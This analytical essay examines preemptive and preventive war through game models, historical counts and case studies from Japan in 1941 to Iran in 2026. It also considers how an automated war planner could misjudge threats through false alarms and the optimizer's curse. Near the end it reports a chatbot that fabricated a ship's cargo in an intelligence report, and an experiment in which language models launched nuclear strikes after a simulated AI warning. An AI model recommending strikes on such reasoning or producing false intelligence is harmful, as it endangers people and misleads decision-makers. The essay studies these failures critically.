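The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner objects that games of this kind explain failures to cooperate better than they explain war. In Jervis's version of the stag hunt, the bad outcome is that both sides arm, but armed rivals can remain at peace for decades. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge in their 2004 paper that an arms race might prevent a war by making it too costly to start.

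Fearon makes the related objection that explanations based on the security dilemma or on preemption don't show why the two sides fail to reach a settlement. A game in which players can only strike or wait can't explain this failure, because it gives them no way to offer a settlement.

The objection is strongest against models of arming. When the choice is whether to launch a surprise attack, the game can explain why the two sides never bargain. Negotiation takes time, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that war may be unavoidable if one side can attack before the two have signed a treaty. An unenforceable treaty would not remove the temptation to strike first either. Even if a treaty could be enforced, a government that doesn't know how much its rival dreads war may demand too much and cause the talks to fail.

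Baliga and Sjöström also describe a game in which defensive preparations can lead to war. Each side first decides whether to mobilize, and only a side that has mobilized can attack. Staying unmobilized is therefore a credible sign of peaceful intentions, but it leaves a government exposed if its rival would attack no matter what. If both mobilize, each takes the other's preparations as a sign of hostility and attacks, even if both mobilized only for safety.

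Suppose the planner in the running example is sure that its rival will mobilize. If the planner mobilizes too, both sides attack and it gets 35. If it doesn't, it gets 20 if the rival is an unconditional aggressor and 80 if the rival mobilized only out of fear and now sees no threat. The planner should mobilize only if it thinks the rival is more than 75 percent likely to be an unconditional aggressor. More aggressive planners would mobilize at a lower probability, and two of them could end up in a war that both had hoped to avoid.

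This answers only part of the objection. The game explains how mobilization can turn a crisis into a war, but it takes the dispute and the value of peace as given, so it does not explain why the two governments failed to settle in the months or years before either had to decide whether to mobilize.

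## How often have governments struck first, and what did they calculate?

Governments have fought very few preemptive wars, which would be common if fear fed on fear as easily as it does in these games. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose 1995 study Betts cites, counted only three in the twentieth century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbors in June 1967. Betts thinks only the Israeli attack was clearly right. China feared that the American forces advancing toward its border would continue into China, but Betts is almost certain they wouldn't have.

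Preventive wars are more common than preemptive ones, but how much more common depends on who counts them and how. Betts points out that most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively, so a count that accepts attackers' own explanations will be very high.

### What the counts depend on

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, tried to avoid relying on the attackers' explanations. He used existing databases on the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. These databases record which side made the first attack in strength and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the status quo would attack a revisionist only because it felt it had to.

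| Attacker | Defender | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Content | 53 | No |

The 15 clear cases are 19 percent of the total. Adding the 11 doubtful ones brings the share to 33 percent.

To choose a figure in between, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, measured by things like population, steel production and military spending. Revisionists that attacked content states averaged 70 percent. The attackers in the doubtful wars were mostly weak, and Lindley calculated that about 8 of those 11 wars probably belonged with the clear cases. That makes 23 of the 79 wars, or 29 percent, which is his best estimate.

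This last step assumes that weak attackers are frightened and strong ones are ambitious. But in the two-period model of preventive war, the attacker is always the side more likely to win. Lindley's figures don't refute the model, because power is not the same as the chance of winning. Still, many of the wars he counted may not be the kind the model describes.

The coding rules also produce some odd results. North Vietnam counts as revisionist and the United States as the attacker, so the Vietnam War is coded as preemptive or preventive, which Lindley concedes many analysts would dispute. He kept this coding because correcting only the mistakes he happened to notice could have biased the total. If the attacker is instead defined as the side that took the first military action of any kind, Poland counts as the attacker in the Second World War. The two definitions give different attackers in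 22 of the 79 wars, although switching between them raises the number of clear cases only from 15 to 17.

Other cases aren't counted at all. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor killed far too few people to qualify as a war. The databases treat the Second World War as a single war, so they don't count Japan's decision to attack the United States separately. A government can also be both ambitious and afraid of decline, but if it attacks a state that is content, these rules count only the ambition.

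Lindley's total is compatible with Reiter's much smaller one because Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars together. He could not separate them because the databases do not show how imminent a threat was. He found that the two kinds together made up 15 to 18 percent of wars in the nineteenth century and 30 to 39 percent after 1945. But there were only 23 wars after 1945, so coding three or four of them differently would remove most of the increase.

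Governments that start wars have become less likely to win them. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started the war won 55 percent of 79 wars, but only 33 percent of those since 1945. In Lindley's 15 clear cases, the attacker won 7, compared with 35 of the 53 wars that revisionists started against content states. Three more wins among the 15 would have closed that gap. A government may sensibly fight a war it will probably lose if it expects to do even worse later. But a planner that bases its estimate of the value of striking first on its own generals' optimistic forecasts is relying on a kind of forecast that has usually been wrong.

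These counts all start from wars, so they don't show how often a government that expected to decline decided to attack. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, came closer by studying pairs of states. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a stand-in for what leaders expected. The better a state's future chances of winning a war, the more likely the other state was to start one. This is better evidence for the theory than a count of wars, but the forecasts reflect what a well-informed outsider could have predicted, and leaders may have believed something else.

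### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs are a good test because researchers have recorded attacks that governments considered as well as those they carried out. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most happened during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iran and Iraq's attacks on each other's reactors in the 1980s. Only a handful took place outside a war, and the best known are Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

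The list of attacks that governments considered and then dropped is about as long. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the crisis of 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994, according to Defense Secretary William Perry, the Clinton administration was "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's program, but the two countries reached a deal.

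Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), analyzed both kinds of case from 1941 to 2000. They found that states are more likely to attack when they think the rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to deter them. Fuhrmann adds that every country without nuclear weapons attacked in this way was undemocratic, although several democracies built or considered building the bomb.

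The finding about retaliation and condemnation is surprising, because leaders often give those reasons for holding back. Indian officials said they feared international condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. George W. Bush wrote that the US Air Force could easily have destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, but that bombing a country without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". One possible explanation for the finding is that the states with most to fear from a rival's retaliation also fear its bomb the most. Some of them would attack despite the risk, making it look in the statistics as if the risk made no difference.

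Such attacks may be getting more common. Horschig finds an increasing trend between 1942 and 2023 in the data for *Turning a Blind Eye*. It is less clear that they work. Betts points out that Iraq developed a way to enrich uranium within a decade of the Osirak raid, which many people regard as a success. He can't tell whether the raid delayed the Iraqi program or spurred it on.

### Japan, 1941

In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets in response to its occupation of southern Indochina. The freeze soon cut off the American oil that Japan depended on. On November 5 the head of the Cabinet Planning Board, Suzuki Teiichi, told a conference held before the emperor that Japan would have about 8.4 million kiloliters of oil at the start of December and would use 5.2 million in the first year of a war. He projected that even with some oil from the Dutch East Indies, which Japan planned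 to conquer, the surplus above a minimum reserve would be 2.55 million kiloliters after one year and only 0.15 million after two.

The Japanese navy faced a second deadline. Its fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one, roughly the ratio that Japanese strategists thought they needed to have a chance. The navy expected American shipbuilding to reduce the ratio to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki argued that if Japan did nothing, its ships would have no fuel in two years and it would become a third-class country.

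Those forecasts of decline were broadly right, but the leaders misjudged what a war would achieve. They could foresee how to get through the first two years but admitted that they couldn't predict much beyond that. They hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that the Americans would lose the will to go on. They expected to lose at most about a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but in 1944 they lost well over three million tons, and the captured oil could no longer reach Japan. Young officials at the government's Total War Research Institute had simulated the war that summer and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo heard their findings and replied that real wars do not unfold as such exercises do.

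Japan's decision doesn't fit the simple two-period model of preventive war well. If the odds of winning had been proportional to fleet size, Japan's chance would have been about 41 percent, too low for a state in the model to attack. But in the model the rising side makes generous offers while it is still weak, whereas the United States was demanding that Japan withdraw from China. The Japanese army would not agree to that, so the only alternative to war was to run out of oil.

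A planner given the same figures, the same two options and a two-year horizon would probably have recommended war as well. Even if all the figures were accurate, the recommendation would have been wrong because it left out the option of withdrawal and ignored everything after 1943. About three million Japanese died in the war, and in 1945 Japan lost its entire empire, far more than the United States had asked it to give up in 1941.

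### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The American advantage was also limited. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they did not think it would make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. So a first strike would probably not have ended the threat, even when striking was safest for the United States itself.

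Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. Betts names Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson among the advocates. President Truman publicly rejected the idea in September 1950, and the air force suspended Anderson as head of the Air War College.

The most famous advocate was the game theorist John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons. After his death in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him as having said of the Russians in 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark contains no calculation, though people often take it as an example of where game theory leads. Von Neumann had grounds other than game theory for his view. He had detested communism since living briefly under a communist government in Hungary in 1919, and he thought war was coming in any case. In 1951 he wrote to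 Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war.

That belief is enough to produce his recommendation without advanced mathematics. In the running example, a planner scores striking at 50. It scores waiting at 26 if it puts the chance of war at 90 percent, and at 68 if it puts the chance at 20 percent. Von Neumann and Truman could have agreed about how terrible each outcome would be and still disagreed about whether to attack, because they differed on how likely war was, and game theory gave von Neumann no special insight into that likelihood.

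The official case against preventive war was partly practical and partly moral. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States grave damage. It still rejected a surprise attack, on the grounds that an attack probably would not force the Soviet Union to give in and that the idea would be "repugnant" to many Americans.

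President Eisenhower took longer to reject preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet arsenal grew too large. By then Eisenhower had turned against the idea. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. At the end of 1954 his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

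Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's released files, advocates of such a war never got a serious hearing. The paper says moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Betts says that officials not far below the top of the government seriously considered the proposals. Eisenhower's letter suggests that the idea reached the top as well.

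The threat that had alarmed the advocates changed when Stalin died in March 1953, and the Cold War ended decades later without a direct war between the superpowers. Betts concludes that waiting was wise and that the advocates had overestimated how willing the communist powers were to attack. The outcome supports him, but one outcome can't show how likely war was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 30 percent, waiting would still have turned out well 70 percent of the time.

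### The United States and China's bomb, 1963 to 1964

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia, and he looked for ways to stop China's nuclear program. Fuhrmann describes options that included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or tolerate an American attack on it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

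American analysts had trouble estimating how long the United States had to strike before China's first nuclear test. In August 1964 they reported that the test site was nearly ready but that the test would probably not take place until after the end of the year. China tested its bomb on October 16. The analysts had also misunderstood how China was making the bomb. They suspected a plant at Baotou of producing plutonium, but the first Chinese bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, so a raid could have destroyed the Baotou plant without delaying the bomb.

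Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia very much, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would know that using the bomb meant its own destruction. An attack could delay the program by a few years at most, and the United States could not be sure it had found all the important sites. Johnson thought the gain was too small to justify the political damage and the risk of a larger war.

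President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers met on September 15, 1964, seven weeks before an election in which he was presenting himself as the less warlike candidate. They decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets again showed no interest. In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program on its own, but it also decided against it.

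The most influential part of Robert Johnson's analysis was its lower estimate of the threat. In the running example's terms, Kennedy had assumed that a Chinese bomb would greatly reduce the value of peace. If it reduced that value only from 80 to 75, a strike that might fail was not worth considering.

China did not use its bomb to conquer its neighbors, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. Betts remarks that Mao went overnight from dire threat to tacit ally against the Soviet Union. China is now building up its nuclear forces quickly, but the United States gained decades of safety without a war. Planners in 1964 could not have expected a raid to gain it more than a few years.

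### Iran, 2025 and 2026

When Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. This was the best figure available, and estimates of Iran's intentions were much less certain. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could build a bomb within a year and perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

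Israel also had a temporary advantage. It had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defenses the year before. Both could recover, so Israel would have had a preventive reason to act quickly even if Iran's nuclear work had not been advancing.

On June 22, the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites, and the fighting stopped two days later. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the program. On February 28, 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing a settlement, the two allies attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

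American politicians disagreed about whether an Iranian attack was imminent. Senator Mark Warner, whom Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed beforehand, said there was no evidence that Iran was going to strike the United States first. Trump said that, in his opinion, Iran was going to strike first. He also warned that Iran was developing missiles that could reach the United States, but the Defense Intelligence Agency did not expect it to have them before 2035. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, published in March, the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane (2026) argues that the official letter in which the United States justified the war to the United Nations fails to identify a legal basis for the attack.

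Rubio argued for the war on the grounds that Iran would retaliate against American bases after an Israeli attack. That risk depended largely on what Israel did, and Washington had some influence over Israel. A planner could misjudge the chance of attack by treating that risk as fixed, and would then recommend striking first. If it also considers restraining the ally, it may find that it can remove most of the risk without a war.

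The 2025 strikes on Iran have had mixed results so far. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants they knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on June 12. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day and made the visit impossible. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

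The IAEA also can't establish the present size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, and the figure of 440.9 kilograms still dates from the day of the first attack, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi called this lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" in September, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported. A planner would judge the campaign a success by the number of buildings destroyed, but it would now have much less information for estimating the chance of an Iranian bomb than it had on June 12, 2025.

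Fuhrmann had identified both main difficulties years earlier. Iraq and Syria each had one crucial facility when Israel attacked them, while Iran had several, which made success considerably less likely. He also warned that Iran might respond by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Iran did so in 2026, causing the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. By November the Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both broke down, and the conflict continues.

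Analysts disagree about who is winning. In June, The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* argued that Iran was losing in the long run and that the allies should consolidate their gains. A month later, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) described Iran as dictating the terms of the peace. In November, *The Iran War* (Schmitt, 2026) argued that the United States had won nearly every military engagement but was losing the war. The outcome could still change, but the attack has not produced the quick, decisive result that would have best justified it.

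### Why leaders held back

Israel's decision not to strike first in October 1973 is the hardest to explain as the choice of a simple planner. On the morning of October 6, Israeli leaders had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff asked for permission to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she thought Israel would then get no help from abroad. The 2006 RAND study *Striking First* cites this as a case in which adverse political consequences outweighed a considerable military advantage. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, but American weapons began arriving by air within about a week.

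With an attack all but certain, Meir's choice to wait makes sense only if the value of striking first includes the loss of American support. Suppose the strike is worth 50 on military grounds, as in the running example, but losing an ally subtracts 40. Striking is then worth 10, and waiting to be attacked is worth 20. A planner would get this right only if its model included allies who care who fired first, and a model with only the two opposing sides would leave them out.

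Doubts about whether a strike will work are easier to include, because military planners already think about them. The Harmon committee's doubts about bombing the Soviet Union and Robert Johnson's about bombing China can both be included by lowering the value assigned to striking first. The danger is that the planner will consider only the targets it knows about. The raids on China that American officials considered in 1963 and 1964 might well have scored highly in a model that included the nuclear plant at Baotou but not the one at Lanzhou.

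Modeling the hope that the threat will fade requires more. The planner must allow for the rival's intentions to change, perhaps because a leader dies or a new enemy appears, and must be able to decide again later. It needs to give some weight to the possibility that enemies will stop being enemies, which has happened often. It doesn't need to predict specific events such as Nixon's visit to Beijing, which nobody could have predicted in 1953. If it assumes that today's hostility will continue unchanged, it will always treat the rival's growing strength as a growing danger.

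Sometimes the threat grows instead. Betts's best example of a preventive war that governments should perhaps have fought is a French attack on Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland while his army was still weak. France held back, and hardly anyone foresaw what would follow. But Betts is not sure that removing Hitler would have prevented a later war, because Germany would still have been powerful and resentful.

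Of the reasons not to strike first, moral aversion is the one a planner is most likely to miss. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, as advisers discussed a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Robert Kennedy passed a note that read: "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." Estimates of missiles and casualties leave out this aversion. A model can include some of its consequences, such as public anger or the loss of allies, but the planner will still recommend a surprise attack whenever it expects to avoid them. As with illegality, only an explicit penalty or ban would prevent that.

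It is hard to know how much each of these reasons mattered. Leaders who decide against a war rarely announce that they considered it, and when they explain the decision later, they may prefer to remember acting on principle rather than doubting that the bombers would succeed. Historians reconstructed the U.S. government's debate over the Chinese bomb from documents that stayed secret for decades. Many other governments have never released such records.

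Wars are almost impossible to hide, but a decision not to attack may leave no public record. Comparing attacks carried out with attacks considered is therefore likely to make governments look more willing to strike than they are. Suppose historians know of ten preventive attacks and ten occasions on which a government seriously considered one and held back. Leaders would seem to strike half the time. If governments also held back on another 30 occasions that left no public record, the true figure is one in five. A planner that learned from the historical record would need to correct for this, and nobody knows how large the correction should be.

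## How often would the planner attack a rival that meant no harm

Few crises hide a surprise attack, so even a good warning system will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that 1 crisis in 100 hides a real attack. A warning system raises the alarm in 95 percent of those crises and in 5 percent of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 crises, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
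| **Attack planned** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No attack planned** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is 16 percent. A planner with a strike threshold of 0.5 waits, but one whose closing window has lowered its threshold to 0.14 strikes. It starts 590 wars, 495 of them (84 percent) against rivals that were not about to attack.

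The planner is correct to strike by its own scoring. Its threshold is 0.14 because it now values peace at only 55. After an alarm, waiting is worth 49.4 on average and striking is worth 50. The planner therefore gains 0.6 of a point per alarm by striking, and it starts about five unnecessary wars for each necessary one. Its objective doesn't count the harm to the rivals it wrongly attacks.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the system caught every attack, an alarm would still mean only a 17 percent chance of one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that chance to 49 percent. The share of crises in which the rival is about to attack matters just as much. With the original system, an alarm means a 2 percent chance of attack if that share is 1 in 1,000, and a 68 percent chance if it is 1 in 10. Nobody knows the true share, so two planners with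 the same sensors and the same values could disagree about whether to strike.

A second alarm raises the chance that the rival is attacking from 16 percent to 78 percent, but only if the two warning systems make errors independently. If both systems misread the same radar track, the chance stays at 16 percent.

### The optimizer's curse

The planner can also be wrong about its own plans, and it will tend to overestimate the value of the one it chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option is more likely to be ranked first if its estimate happens to be too high.

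In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of each option's value have a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better than the others, but it shrinks more slowly than the original article reported. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the difference to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 they first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option only 73 percent of the time.

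In the running example, waiting is worth 74 if the risk of attack is 10 percent. Suppose the planner knows this but has to estimate the value of its strike plans. Each plan is really worth 50, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 15.

| Strike plans considered | Chance that at least one scores above 74 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 30 | 82% |

A planner that considers enough ways of attacking will probably find one that seems better than peace. Software that drafts plans in seconds makes it easy to consider 30 of them. Plans from the same staff or software share many assumptions, so the table exaggerates the effect by treating their errors as independent. But a shared error can make every plan look too good.

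Overrating a plan does more harm when the plan can't be reversed. A planner that overrates dispersing its forces can bring them back the next week, but it can't take back a first strike. If it reviews its decision every day, it also has many chances to overestimate the risk of attack, and one large enough overestimate triggers a strike. Suppose the risk is really 10 percent throughout a month-long crisis, the planner strikes if its estimate exceeds 50 percent, and each day's estimate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On any one day, the estimate has about a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If the errors are independent from day to day, the chance of crossing it at least once in 30 days is about 50 percent.

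Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the planner would have expected before doing the analysis. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is

$$\text{prior mean}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate}-\text{prior mean})$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma$ is that of the errors. Suppose experience suggests that strike plans are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is then 100/325, or about 0.31. If the best of the 30 plans has an estimated value of 80, its corrected value is about 59, and the planner waits.

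The correction doesn't change the decision if all the options have the same prior and equally uncertain estimates, because it then shrinks the estimates equally and their order stays the same, as readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* noted in the comments. The correction matters here because the planner knows far more about what another week of peace is like than about how a war would go.

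Choosing the prior is harder. Few past wars closely resemble the one under consideration, and a staff that wants to attack can pick the ones that make attacking look good. Lindley's count, in which attackers won 7 of the 15 clearest preemptive or preventive wars, would be a less optimistic starting point. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to minimize regret about the choice.

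### VRYAN

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to judge when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified most of the review in 2015.

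According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 safe and preferred 70, while a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. According to one passage, whose source is still secret, the Soviet Union would have launched a preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40.

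The score could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if Washington had done nothing, so it did not measure whether the United States wanted a war. An attack triggered by the score would have been preventive rather than preemptive, since relative weakness is not a sign that an attack is imminent. The United States had held back when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, an obvious counterexample to the model's central assumption that a strong enough United States would be tempted to attack.

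KGB officers abroad looked for more direct signs of an attack, such as lights on late at night in British government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe the alarming reports they sent to Moscow, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Such reports produce more false alarms without making a real attack easier to detect.

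It is less clear how much the Soviet leaders believed any of this. American intelligence estimates in 1984 judged that they did not really expect an attack. The 1990 review found those estimates overconfident and concluded that the fear was genuine, especially during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that accounts of this war scare exaggerate the danger. By 1991 the Soviet Union was far weaker than in 1984 and falling apart, and the United States still did not attack.

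### Iraq, 2003

American intelligence agencies told the government in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded the following March, and its inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

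The agencies had good reasons to be suspicious at first. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after its defeat in 1991 it hid a biological program from United Nations inspectors for years. The analysts' main mistake was how they treated new evidence. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made up his story. American interrogators had not questioned him before the war. When other sources seemed to support his story, analysts gave them too much weight.

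Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a weapons program exists, then receives three reports, each five times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 125 to 1, or about 99 percent. If all three come from the same defector, the odds rise to only 5 to 1, or about 83 percent.

The difference becomes much larger when inspectors look for the weapons and find nothing. Suppose a search has a 70 percent chance of finding a program that exists. After two independent searches that find nothing, the analyst who counted one defector three times still puts the chance of a program at 92 percent, while the analyst who counted him once puts it at 31 percent. United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 without finding the suspected stockpiles. Many American officials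 took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them, and on that view no search could have proved Iraq innocent.

Saddam Hussein made the error more likely by being slow to dispel the suspicion, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming also allows for attacks on states that have no weapons program. But a better estimate might not have prevented the Iraq War. The Bush administration had other reasons to remove Saddam, and even 31 percent is far above the 1 percent at which Cheney would have treated a threat as certain.

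### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN first reported the incident in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

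An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Commanders were used to trusting reports in that format.

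Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation, and the ship continued.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Schuler (2026) noted in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

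Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on the same public reporting, so it doesn't corroborate the story. The material they released does not independently establish what happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

Boarding a ship is not a first strike, and China might only have protested, but the case shows how a fairly accurate tool can mislead an analyst when the threat is rare. Suppose 1 ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven ships it flags will be harmless.

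The check that stopped the boarding may not have been routine. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them.

### Do people overrule a mistaken warning?

A survey experiment tested whether people would reject a false AI warning of nuclear attack. The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 1 minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the researcher had written but attributed to a military AI system.

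The first four crises were practice, and after each one the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were reliable in all four for one group, but for another group it badly overestimated the danger in one. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

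| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

People who had seen only a reliable AI launched more than three times as often as people without one, though most still refused. A single earlier failure removed the effect. This suggests an easy way to train operators, which is to let them see the system make a serious mistake before they have to rely on it.

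The AI had been right all four times, so the people who trusted it had some reason to. But four is a very short record. A system that was wrong in one crisis out of five would still get four in a row right 41 percent of the time.

The percentages correspond to only 11 of 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 of 34 without any AI, so the main result depends on a handful of decisions. About two thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested their response to a bad warning. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't show whether people were deferring to AI in particular or would have deferred to any adviser with a good record. Real commanders might be more careful because the stakes are real, or less careful because they are tired and have trusted the system for years.

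The same experiment put two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' place, with ten runs per condition. Without the AI warning, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a warning from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. A second AI system added to check the first may therefore provide little protection if it can see the first one's conclusion.

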